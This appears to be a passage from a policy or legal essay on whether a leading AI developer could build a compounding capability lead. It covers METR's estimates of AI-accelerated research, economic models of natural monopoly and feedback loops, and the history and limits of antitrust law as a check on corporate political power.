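METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up but called this very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave almost no weight to informal polls in which employees thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. The 1.9 figure may also exaggerate the acceleration, because Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

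Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. In September 2026 it announced that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings. In August it had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

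METR's conclusions are not easy to check either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made verification harder but argued that publishing the details could help others go faster.

The length of leads depends largely on whether Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Suppose Leadco and a rival start level, and Leadco improves at 1.9 times the old pace while the rival improves at 1.4 times. After a year, Leadco would be ahead by half a year of progress at the old pace, which would take the rival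 about four months to make up. By the end of a four-year lawsuit, the rival would be about 17 months behind, so a lead like Leadco's could grow from nothing during a single case.

The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may not be real. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.4 also includes Anthropic, so it does not measure its rivals alone. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so we can't tell whether one developer is pulling away or all of them are speeding up together. METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. A competition authority can demand internal records, as the FTC did in its 2024 study of AI partnerships, so it could make that comparison without an invitation.

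## What economic models say about whether one AI firm can stay ahead

The measurements do not show whether one developer has begun to pull away from the others. Economic models cannot show this either, but they can show what would have to be true for a leader to stay ahead. Economists first considered whether training a model might cost too much for more than one company to afford. For a decisive capability lead, it matters more that a developer with better AI may be able to use it to do AI research faster than its rivals.

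### When one firm is cheapest

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything customers want at a lower cost than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, and two firms would split Q into Q1 and Q2, the condition is C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2). Water pipes are the textbook case because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to deliver the same water.

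Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it costs $2 for every million words. If customers want 500 million batches of a million words, one developer can supply them for $2 billion. Two developers that each trained a model and served half the customers would spend $3 billion in total, or 50% more. If demand were ten times as large, the totals would be $11 billion and $12 billion, and the second training run would add only 9%. One developer can supply the market for less than two in both cases, as with almost any software, so an authority can conclude little from this without knowing how large the training cost is compared with sales.

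Price competition makes entry riskier. If the two models were identical, each developer would keep undercutting the other until the price approached $2, and neither would recover its $1 billion. A company that foresaw this would not train the second model.

### Why the frontier might narrow to one company

Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning models are expensive to train but cheap to query, and that the first product on a market collects fresh user data before any competitor can. Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe his argument at length and reject it in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, similarly concluded that the most capable models, such as GPT-4, tend towards natural monopoly, but they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

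When Korinek and Vipra wrote their earlier paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, their *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) counted 16 laboratories that had overtaken the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models would have preferred OpenAI's only about 55% of the time. The paper described the competition as fierce, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

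Korinek and Vipra saw a growing tendency towards monopoly because spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. If a market yields $10 billion a year after running costs, and a developer must spend $1 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier, the market has room for ten developers. If training costs then triple every year while the yield only doubles, it has room for four after two years and one after four. If the yield also triples, it still has room for ten. They did not claim to know whether costs or yields would grow faster, though they thought rising costs had helped push Inflection and Character.AI into deals with larger companies.

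Their other worry was that the market could "tip", as online platform markets did in the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years and a few survivors then earned monopoly profits. AI models lack one cause of tipping that Zheng described in social networks, where users attract other users. But customers are slow to switch, and a large technology company can combine a model with its own chips, cloud service, data and office software. It could then deny those inputs to rivals, and could also charge customers less because its chip and model businesses need not each add a profit margin.

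### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think the cost of training is small compared with the market it opens. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, a rough figure of $5 billion to run ChatGPT, and expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. On those numbers, training would cost less than a tenth of expected revenue.

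That comparison probably understates the fixed cost. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for failed experiments, researchers' salaries and a new model every few months, and none of these costs depends on how many customers it has. Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier developers are losing a lot of money and attribute the losses mainly to research and growth. If they are right, most research spending belongs with the fixed costs, and the market has room for fewer companies than the price of one training run suggests.

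Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that rivals can follow a leader quickly and at much lower cost. Better methods keep making it cheaper to reach any given level of capability, and the cost halves about every eight months by an Epoch AI estimate they cite. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure left out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work at about the same price.

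Performance also rises very slowly with computing power. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much computing power, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power reaches about 80% of the leader's performance. Most customers might find that good enough, but it would be less useful in a direct contest, such as when the rival's AI is defending software that the leader's AI is trying to break into.

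The critics of the natural monopoly argument have a strong case on user data. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning in virtual environments. Engineers build problems whose answers a computer can check, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right answers. A rival with good engineers and enough chips can do this without hundreds of millions of users. Korinek and Vipra had already doubted that user data was the main source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for physical work. For instance, a model learning an electrician's job might have to watch real repairs on video and direct the person doing them.

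They add that customers may want more than one supplier. Someone who prefers Claude's writing and ChatGPT's mathematics may pay for both, which partly protects each company from price competition.

Goldstein and Salib defend a modest amount of market power. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their inventions. In their account, about four companies at the AI frontier earn high profits for a few months, until cheaper followers take those profits away and the leaders have to invent something new. If a natural monopoly emerged anyway, they suggest, the best response might be to do "nothing, at least for now".

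This defence works only while the profits are temporary, as judges assumed they were when they protected successful monopolists. It gives no reason to tolerate a leader whose followers are falling further behind. It also covers only prices and innovation, and a company can have great power without charging high prices. Goldstein and Salib themselves sketch a world in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of world output, at a profit margin of 1%. An antitrust authority would find no monopoly pricing, although much of the world economy would depend on those four companies.

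### If the leader stops releasing its models

Fast-following has worked against leaders that sold their best models. Leadco doesn't sell its best model, so followers would lose some of what they learn from. They could not test the model to find out what it did well, use it as a research assistant, or train their own models on its answers, as xAI did with OpenAI's. They would also learn less from publications, since laboratories became much more secretive after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

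Rivals would still have other ways to catch up. Performance would still rise slowly with computing power, so a rival with fewer chips could get fairly close if it knew the right methods. Academics and other companies would keep finding cheaper ways to train models. Researchers would still change jobs, and Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire people from the leading laboratories. Fast-following would probably continue at a slower pace, but there is no good estimate of how much slower.

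A follower would also constrain the leader less if the leader kept its best model secret. When a leader sells its models, a rival six months behind can force down the price of every model more than six months old. When the leader instead uses a secret model to design drugs or write software, the rival can enter those markets six months later, but it cannot undo what the leader did in the meantime, which might include patenting the drugs or signing customers to long contracts.

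### A lead that feeds on itself

The natural monopoly debate is mostly about the cost of serving customers. Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that does not depend on customers. A laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones, so it can extend its lead as long as progress does not become too difficult too quickly. Goldstein and Salib do not address this possibility.

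A simple model of two developers shows when the gap between them grows. Measure capability in months of progress at the pace research had before AI sped it up, so that a gap of six means the leader is six such months ahead. The result depends on two quantities:

- *Feedback* is how much faster a developer's research becomes with each extra month of capability. At 5%, a developer that is ten months further on does research faster by half of the old pace.
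- *Spread* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, through publications, new staff or the leader's products.

Each month, the leader's faster research widens the gap by the feedback rate, and rivals' learning narrows it by the spread rate. Next month's gap is therefore this month's gap × (1 + feedback rate − spread rate). The gap grows when the feedback rate is higher than the spread rate and shrinks when it is lower.

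The table starts with a gap of six and sets feedback at 5%. The last column gives the follower's delay in calendar time, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The delay starts at 5.4 months.

| Spread per month | Gap after one year | Gap after four years | Delay after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.5 | About a day |
| 5% | 6 | 6 | About two weeks |
| 2% | 8.6 | 25 | About two months |
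| None | 10.8 | 62 | 5.4 months |

With no spread, the gap in capability grows tenfold, but the follower stays 5.4 months behind the leader. It goes through the same stages and speeds up in the same way, only later. The capability gap grows because the leader comes to make far more progress in 5.4 months.

So a firm can hold a decisive lead even with a fast follower behind it. In either year, a customer waits about five months for a cheaper version of the leader's model. But a government that has to resist the leader today faces a gap worth more than five years of progress at the old pace, up from six months at the start. Goldstein and Salib's evidence on fast-following concerns the delay, so it is useful for predicting prices but much less useful for judging the leader's power.

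The numbers are only illustrative. The leader's research speed starts at 1.3 times the old pace and reaches 2.3 times after a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, falls within that range. After four years the leader's research would be more than 13 times as fast as before, and there is no evidence that feedback could stay that strong for so long.

The constant delay also depends on the two developers having equal resources. If the follower had fewer chips and did only 80% as much research as the leader at the same capability, its delay would grow from 5.4 months to about 15 months after four years without any spread of ideas. If ideas spread at 2% a month, the delay would be about seven and a half months, so a small flow of ideas makes up for much of a shortage of chips.

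Antitrust law can do little to stop a leader from using a good model to build a better one, because that is competition on the merits. It can do more to protect rivals' access to resources and the spread of knowledge between firms. An authority could challenge contracts that keep chips from rivals, or agreements between companies not to hire each other's researchers. Korinek and Vipra suggest countering the feedback loop by making the leader share its research or open its best tools to outsiders, but an authority could not normally require either.

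### What makes the feedback strong or weak

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which people and AI systems together find more efficient ways to train models. That efficiency and the available computing power then determine how capable the next models are. The loop is strong only if more capable models are much better at finding further efficiencies.

Bottlenecks can limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run on its chips. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. An even better coding model would hardly help the team, but more chips would. Leadco's reservation of 40% of the world's advanced chips could therefore also relieve its own bottleneck while making its rivals'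 worse.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a laboratory's people, models and procedures as one system and includes two more limits. First, advances may get harder to find as capability rises. If each month of progress made research 7% faster but the next advance 9% harder, the net feedback would be minus 2%. A six-month gap would then shrink to about 2.3 months in four years, even if no ideas spread, because the leader would reach the hard problems first. Second, the laboratory must wait before it can use a better model in its own research. If training and testing take six months, the leader benefits from a better model only about twice a year.

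*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that the strength of the self-improvement loop is hard to estimate because it has so many inputs and possible bottlenecks. The spread of capabilities to rivals is at least as hard to measure. Economists can therefore say what would make a lead compound, but not yet whether the leading developers have reached that point. Evidence of both the loop's strength and the rate of spread would appear first in internal records, such as how long experiments wait for chips and how much research AI systems do without help.

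### Companies without the usual size limit

A developer that stayed ahead might still become too large to run well. The number of pairs of people who might need to coordinate grows from 45 in a team of ten to almost 500,000 in a company of 1,000. Managers have to monitor employees who are also looking after their own careers, and departments compete for money or hide bad news.

Wei Dai (2019), in the online essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that the costs of coordinating people stop companies from growing. Size has advantages, including spreading fixed costs over more sales, but at some point coordination costs outweigh them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual work people can. A company whose workers were all AGIs that shared the chief executive's goals would avoid nearly all the costs of conflicting goals, and could grow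 much larger. Looking only at efficiency, Wei Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AI to outcompete the rest.

The argument assumes that the AI workers share the chief executive's aims, which developers cannot yet guarantee. Even copies with the same aims would know different things and have to exchange information about local conditions. The most important assumption for antitrust is that rivals lack equally good AI. If every company had it, all of them could grow, and Wei Dai's reasoning would predict one or a few giants, but not which companies they would be. If one company had a compounding lead, it would be the most likely giant.

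American and European law would mostly allow this growth if the company achieved it by building its own products. Buyers might gain at first. If a model maker adds 50% to costs of $10 and an application maker adds another 50% to that price, customers pay $22.50, but a single company that adds 50% once would charge $15. Prices could therefore keep falling until no independent competitor was left to hold them down.

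### What a monopolist could charge

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, assume that a foreign company already has an AI monopoly and study a country that imports its service. The monopolist can charge each company a fixed fee for access plus a fee for use.

The supplier raises its price per task and its access fee until companies would be almost as well off without AI. For example, a company that saved $1 million a year by using AI for 100,000 tasks might pay up to $10 a task. If an authority capped the price at $5 a task, the supplier could add an access fee of $500,000 and collect the same total. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government has to regulate both fees. The European ban on excessive prices could in principle apply to each fee, but the authority would have to notice that the supplier had shifted the charge from one to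 the other.

But the most the supplier can charge falls as more companies adopt AI, because displaced workers become cheaper to hire and doing without AI becomes more attractive.

Those workers may lose twice in this model. First, cheap AI pushes them into other jobs, and the crowding lowers wages. In a standard trade model, a later rise in the price of AI would help them, because employers would go back to hiring people. Athey and Scott Morton instead assume that companies adopt AI either completely or not at all, so a moderate price rise makes goods more expensive without bringing the jobs back. The result is less certain if the rest of the economy needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions.

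In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a country's overall loss depends largely on where the AI monopolist's profits go. In the model, those profits leave the country, which fits most countries that import AI better than it fits the United States. Athey and Scott Morton also expect open models and fast followers to limit a monopolist's power, and their model does not explain how a monopoly would arise or last.

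Athey and Scott Morton identify one way a monopolist's advantage could outlast its technical lead. If companies close their own operations because imported AI is cheaper, their country may find the lost skills, suppliers and organizations expensive to rebuild. The country would then have weaker alternatives when bargaining with the AI supplier or trying to regulate it. If changing suppliers were also expensive, the monopolist could keep that advantage after a rival had caught up. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that a dominant provider could come under the control of a hostile country, which might care less about profit than about weakening the provider's customers.

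## What history and political theory say about antitrust and political power

A supplier that cared more about weakening its customers than about profit would be using a market for a political purpose. The American lawmakers who wrote the antitrust statutes worried about private political power, and judges once treated limiting it as one of the statutes' purposes. Judges now decide cases almost entirely on economic effects. Some scholars and officials want judges to return to the older view, but that would help against a leading AI developer only if a court could apply it.

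### What Sherman and Brandeis feared

Senator John Sherman of Ohio defended his bill against trusts on 21 March 1890. A trust placed competing companies under a single group of trustees, who could then run most of an industry. According to the Congressional Record, Sherman called such control "a kingly prerogative" and argued that a country without a king in politics should not accept one over the necessities of life. He said the trusts' influence already reached state authorities, and warned the Senate to act or prepare for "the socialist, the communist, and the nihilist".

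In some of Sherman's examples, economic and political power were hard to tell apart. Newspapers had just reported that most American smelting companies had formed a trust with $25 million in capital, and Sherman feared it could corner the silver that the government planned to buy as backing for paper money. He also quoted a Michigan judge who doubted that free government could last long where corporations held so much wealth. He thought the United States was "scarcely the equal of a powerful corporation" in court, because one badly paid official had to face the best lawyers the corporation could hire.

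But most of the speech was about prices and competition. The version of the bill he was defending banned arrangements that tended to prevent competition or raise the cost to the consumer. Sherman praised corporations that made goods cheaper, and he left judges to decide which combinations were lawful. The Senate then rewrote the bill. Senator George Hoar, who helped with the new text, told colleagues that a man who won all the business "because nobody could do it as well as he could" was not a monopolist, a statement Leadco's lawyers could quote.

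In 1931 Florida introduced a licence fee that started at $5 for a single shop and rose with the number of shops a company owned. The Supreme Court struck it down. Justice Louis Brandeis, who had advised Woodrow Wilson on antitrust, dissented. In *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, Brandeis (1933) wrote that some private corporations had grown so large that they were "able to dominate the state". He reported that 200 of them, run by a few hundred people, directly controlled about a quarter of national wealth.

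Brandeis's dissent defended a state's right to tax chain stores and did not interpret the Sherman Act. It also described an older way of limiting a company's size, a cap written into its charter. New York allowed business corporations no more than $2 million in capital until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. In his account, the states dropped their caps mainly because companies could incorporate in New Jersey instead, as the seven largest trusts of 1904 had all done. A country that capped the size of AI developers on its own might face the same problem. The dissent is a strong argument for letting lawmakers act against corporate size, but it gave antitrust judges no new power.

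### From small units to consumer welfare

The Second Circuit came closer to making politics part of antitrust law in *Alcoa*. Judge Hand thought Congress might prefer "a system of small producers", each relying on his own skill and character, to one in which most people took direction from a few. He called great industrial consolidations "inherently undesirable, regardless of their economic results", and he read the statutes as an effort to keep industry "in small units" even at some cost. But he would excuse a company that had won through skill alone, so the political purpose did not override that protection.

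Pitofsky, a law professor who later chaired the FTC, tried in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979) to state antitrust's political aims precisely enough to use. He feared that concentrated economic power would breed antidemocratic pressure, and that an economy run by a few giant firms would force the state to take control of them. He also wanted to limit how far private decisions by a few people could control everyone else's welfare.

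Pitofsky's best evidence came from the debates before Congress strengthened merger law in 1950. Representative Emanuel Celler read out a report that blamed German monopolies for bringing Hitler to power. Senator Estes Kefauver said people who lost control of their economic welfare would also "lose the means to direct their political future". Pitofsky found that almost every supporter who spoke in the debates shared these fears.

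He still put economics first, however. He wanted political concerns to influence general rules, such as the market share at which mergers become illegal, but did not want judges to ask whether a particular company threatened democracy. He defended a 1963 Supreme Court decision against a bank merger that would have created a firm with about 30% of the Philadelphia market. The Court had refused to consider whether the larger bank would compete better with New York's banks. He had doubts about a 1966 decision against the merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5% of the market. He also thought the Sherman Act should be flexible enough to stop one family from buying the leading newspaper in each of the country's 20 largest cities, even though newspapers in different cities hardly compete.

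Pitofsky's approach would do little about Leadco. He accepted that the history of the Sherman Act and most judgments would favour a monopoly earned through efficiency over government intervention to prevent it, if the choice were purely between the two.

Robert Bork rejected even this limited role for politics. In *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), he argued that consumer welfare was the only goal judges could legitimately pursue under the antitrust laws. Suppose a merger would cut the price of steel by 3% but make the company big enough to sway a state legislature. A judge who counted both effects would have to decide whether the lower price justified the added political influence. Two honest judges could disagree, and neither could prove the other wrong. Bork thought elected lawmakers should make such choices.

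The Supreme Court moved toward Bork's view. In 1958 it said that competition also helped preserve democratic institutions. In 1977 it again said that competition had social and political advantages, but warned that an antitrust policy divorced from market considerations "would lack any objective benchmarks". In 1979, in a case about whether someone who had overpaid for a hearing aid could sue, it cited Bork and called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription", a phrase judges have used ever since.

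Bork's measure of consumer welfare included gains to producers as well as consumers. Suppose a merger saves a company $5 million a year and raises prices so that customers lose $3 million, of which $2 million becomes extra profit. Bork would have counted a net gain of $4 million, while a test that looked only at buyers would show a loss of $3 million. Hovenkamp (2023), a leading antitrust scholar who defends an economic test, argues that Bork damaged that test badly by finding a benefit even where output fell and prices rose. He thinks this partly explains why so many people now regard the standard as toothless. He adds that, in practice, courts and analysts seldom measure welfare and instead estimate changes in price or output.

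The political view of antitrust once had supporters on the free-market right as well as the left. Katz (2020), in *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*, shows that some founders of the free-market school that produced Bork recognized a political side to antitrust, and that their successors dropped it without explanation. Henry Simons, an economist at Chicago in the 1930s, regarded private monopoly as a danger to democracy and wanted limits on the size of corporations.

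Pitofsky replied to Bork that economics is vague too, since nobody can reliably predict whether a merger between the sixth- and eighth-largest of ten firms will weaken competition or create a stronger challenger to the leaders. This reply works for mergers, because Congress or a court can set a threshold in advance and accept some mistakes. It works less well for a company that grows without merging. Nobody has proposed a measure of AI capability above which a developer becomes a political danger, and a judge who made one up after the event would be applying the kind of vague standard Bork objected to.

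### The revival and its critics

Lina Khan reopened the debate in 2017 with *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. She argued that low prices can hide growing power, and that authorities should also look at market structure, conflicts of interest and a company's control over services its rivals need. Tim Wu made the political case more directly in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), a title borrowed from Brandeis. He would replace the consumer welfare standard with a test of whether conduct protects or damages the competitive process. Crane, in *Antitrust's Unconventional Politics*, points out that the motives for antitrust do not divide neatly between left and right.

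Supporters soon applied the argument to AI. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, von Thun (2023) predicts that a few AI giants would turn their economic weight into influence over regulators, who rely on the companies' expertise. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and he does not measure that influence. He also thinks talk of human extinction distracts policymakers, so he has ordinary lobbying in mind rather than a company that could defy a government.

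Hovenkamp, one of the revival's most persistent critics, objects that breaking up large, efficient companies would often raise prices, which hurts poorer customers most. He also objects that courts cannot judge success or failure against goals nobody can measure. The first objection assumes that buyers' losses should matter more than any political gain, which is the point in dispute, but the second is harder to answer in court.

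Khan's record suggests that she saw this difficulty. She chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, and the suit it filed against Amazon during that time alleged higher prices, worse search results and excessive fees for sellers. It did not argue that the court should act because Amazon had too much political influence, and no American court seems to have ruled against a company on that ground since her article appeared.

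European law may leave more room to consider democracy in antitrust cases. Viktoria Robertson's *Antitrust, Big Tech, and Democracy* (2022) explores how EU competition law could do this. The EU treaties name democracy among the Union's founding values, and the General Court mentioned media plurality in the Android case. In 2023 the Court of Justice also let Germany's competition authority consider whether Meta had broken data-protection rules when deciding whether Meta had abused its dominance. In both cases the authority had already defined a market and found the company dominant in it. Concerns about democracy could strengthen a case like these, but they would not make up for the lack of a market when Leadco keeps its best model to itself.

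### Germany, Japan and the occupying armies

Celler's claim about Hitler still appears in arguments for stronger antitrust, though historians accept only part of it. Henry Turner's 1985 study of German business found that large companies gave the Nazis little money before 1933 and mostly supported other parties. For *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), Daniel Crane used the records of the American officials responsible for breaking up German cartels. He concluded that big business did not put Hitler in office, but that extreme industrial concentration made it easier for him to consolidate power and prepare for war.

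IG Farben, a chemical group formed by merger in 1925, fits that account. It gave the Nazis 400,000 marks in February 1933, after Hitler became chancellor and shortly before an election. That December the government guaranteed a price for IG Farben's coal-based synthetic petrol, which Germany would need in a war. A law passed in July 1933 let ministers force companies into cartels. The regime could direct the economy through a few existing organizations without having to build its own.

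By that reading, the state used the monopoly at least as much as the reverse. A concentrated AI industry could be dangerous in the same way, because a government with authoritarian aims would have to win over or coerce only one or two companies. Splitting the industry beforehand might make that harder. But Germany is a single case, and historians cannot test whether smaller chemical companies would have changed what happened in 1933. The country also had mass unemployment, a recent military defeat and a constitution that let the president rule by decree.

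Ordinary antitrust did very little to IG Farben. In 1942 the American government settled a case against Standard Oil of New Jersey over patent deals with IG Farben that covered synthetic rubber, and the defendants paid $50,000 in fines. The Allies seized IG Farben in November 1945, while they governed Germany. They later divided it, and the three largest successors, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, each eventually outgrew the original company.

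Japan's American occupiers broke up the *zaibatsu*, family-controlled groups with interests in banking, mining, shipping and heavy industry. The four biggest held about a quarter of the paid-up capital of Japanese companies at the end of the war. A commission took over the holding companies and sold their shares to the public, and Japan passed an antitrust law in 1947. The Americans then listed 325 companies for possible reorganization but reorganized fewer than 20, as the Cold War made a strong Japanese economy more valuable to them. Many companies from the same *zaibatsu* later regrouped around banks.

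West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Allies broke up their large companies, and Wu and others count the break-ups among the reasons. The occupiers also wrote or approved new constitutions, removed officials and, in Japan, redistributed farmland, so nobody can say how much the break-ups contributed. The break-ups are even weaker evidence of what courts can do. The Allies had already defeated both countries, so the companies could not resist, and their owners had no independent court to appeal to. Even so, the Allies needed about six years to divide IG Farben into working companies. They could take control of it at once, but a court could not do that to a company able to resist.

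### Whether larger firms have more political influence

Pitofsky wrote in 1979 that there was almost no data on whether one big company was politically stronger than several small ones. Economists have since collected some. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti matched American mergers with reported lobbying expenditure from 1999 to 2017. They compared the merging companies' spending before and after each deal, and used a second method to check whether these companies were about to lobby more anyway. With both methods, they found large and lasting increases in lobbying spending after mergers. Trade associations in the affected industries spent more too, and some merged companies set up their first in-house lobbying teams.

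Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti found a similar pattern in Italy with a different measure. They combined records of Italian companies, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 and counted a company as connected if it employed a local politician. Market leaders were much more likely to be connected than their competitors and much less likely to innovate.

Lobbying also tends to last once it starts. William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra reported in 2014 that only about a tenth of listed American companies lobbied in a given year, but 92% of those that did lobbied again the next year. They attribute this partly to the cost of starting, which large companies can afford more easily. A developer that built a lobbying operation while it was ahead would probably keep it after rivals caught up, so its political influence could become entrenched.

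None of this shows how much the lobbying achieves. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed some 40 studies of campaign contributions and legislators' votes, and about three quarters found no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. But contributions are not lobbying, and a company can shape the details of a bill without changing any legislator's final vote. The studies also cover ordinary companies, whereas a developer whose AI wrote unusually persuasive messages might spend very little and have far more influence than its lobbying reports suggested.

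### Pleading political harm

Suppose the Justice Department sued Leadco because it had become too powerful in Washington. The department would have to show harm to competition in a relevant market, but political influence has no price or units of sale, so neither side could measure Leadco's share or identify substitutes. A private plaintiff suing on the same grounds would lose immediately, because the Supreme Court requires private plaintiffs, unlike the department, to have suffered the kind of injury antitrust law exists to prevent. A voter with less say in politics has not lost money to a restraint on competition.

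The department could look for a market near politics, such as news or political advertising. If Leadco's chatbot had become most people's source of news and Leadco excluded competitors through illegal contracts, the department could bring an ordinary case based on those contracts. The political danger would only help explain why it chose to bring the case. Korinek and Vipra write that if AI could do all the cognitive work people do, the market for the models "would be the entire economy", and keeping it competitive could also check political power. A court could measure a share of that market quite easily, though by then Leadco might be too strong to restrain.

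Judges have also refused to weigh public values when defendants ask them to. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider only the effect on competition, and that the engineers should take their argument to Congress. A judge who followed that ruling could not easily accept a prosecutor's argument that a restraint was bad for democracy.

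If the Justice Department relied on what Leadco had done to gain influence, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would be a further barrier. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, long-distance truckers sued railways in Pennsylvania that had paid for a publicity campaign against them in the 1950s and made parts of it look like the work of independent citizens' groups. The Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even when the aim is to destroy a competitor. In 1965 it extended the protection to a mineworkers' union and large coal companies that had asked the labour secretary for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

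The protection for lobbying is broad. In 1991 the Court applied the same approach to a billboard company in South Carolina that had more than 95% of its local market and friends on the city council, which had passed zoning rules that kept a newcomer out. The justices refused to make an exception for officials who had conspired with a private company, and said complaints about bribery belonged under bribery laws. If Leadco persuaded Congress to require a licence for large AI models, and only Leadco could get one, its competitors would have no antitrust claim based on the lobbying.

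There are a few gaps in the doctrine:

- A company may not use lawsuits or petitions as a sham, where the aim is to burden a rival through the process itself. The Court reads this narrowly, and a lawsuit must be objectively baseless to qualify.
- The protection does not cover rigging a private body. In a 1988 case, a maker of steel conduit and its allies had filled a standards association's meeting with about 230 new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code that many governments adopted. An AI developer that packed the committee writing a private safety standard could face the same liability.
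- Competitors may not use an illegal boycott to put pressure on a government. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

The boycott ruling would matter most if Leadco threatened to cut off the government's access to its models unless Congress dropped a bill. But the lawyers in that case broke the law by agreeing with one another. Leadco would be acting alone, so antitrust law would probably treat its threat as a refusal to deal. The threat might break Leadco's government contracts or other federal laws. European law has no exact equivalent of the American protection for petitioning the government, and the Court of Justice held in 2012 that a drug company abused its dominance when it misled patent offices. Honest lobbying would still be very hard to condemn in Europe.

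Lawmakers can write a test for political influence that officials can apply. British law lets ministers intervene in media mergers to protect plurality. When Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the rest of the broadcaster Sky, the CMA examined how many people got their news from outlets the Murdoch family controlled. In 2018 it advised that the deal would give the family too much influence over public opinion and the political agenda, and the minister made the sale of Sky News a condition of approval. Fox then lost the bidding to Comcast. The method worked because the law specified plurality as the value to protect, officials could measure news audiences, and an elected minister made the decision. Officials could apply the test only because Fox had proposed a merger.

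### Political limits as a side effect

A court that breaks up a company for purely economic reasons might also weaken it politically. Suppose a tax exemption is worth $100 million a year to an industry and lobbying for it costs $30 million. A monopolist would pay for the lobbying. If ten equal companies shared the industry, each would gain $10 million, and none would pay the $30 million alone. They would have to organize, which Pitofsky thought would be as hard as forming a cartel. The evidence that trade associations also lobby more after mergers suggests that companies manage to organize fairly often.

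Competitors may also lobby against one another. In 1976 AT&T persuaded more than 150 members of Congress to sponsor a bill that would have protected its telephone monopoly, though the bill failed. After AT&T's break-up, it and the regional companies argued for years over which of them could enter the other's business, until Congress settled the matter in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Lawmakers at least heard from well-funded companies that disagreed. A break-up that leaves the same owners in charge, as the division of Standard Oil did at first, gives the new companies little reason to disagree.

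Splitting Leadco in two would help with political power that comes from money, customers or control of information. Each half would have a smaller budget, and the two might oppose each other on chip subsidies or access rules. They might still join forces against safety regulation, which would cost them both. If Leadco's power came from what its best model could do, such as finding software flaws or writing propaganda, each half would leave with a copy of the model. More people could then misuse it on their own, although each half would have a rival with the same capability.

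A defendant can also use political influence to weaken such a case. In 1971 President Nixon told a senior Justice Department official to drop an appeal in an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT. The department settled its ITT cases that summer, around the time an ITT subsidiary promised money for the Republican convention. Congress responded with the Tunney Act of 1974, which requires a judge to decide whether a government antitrust settlement is in the public interest and makes the company disclose most of its lobbying about the settlement.

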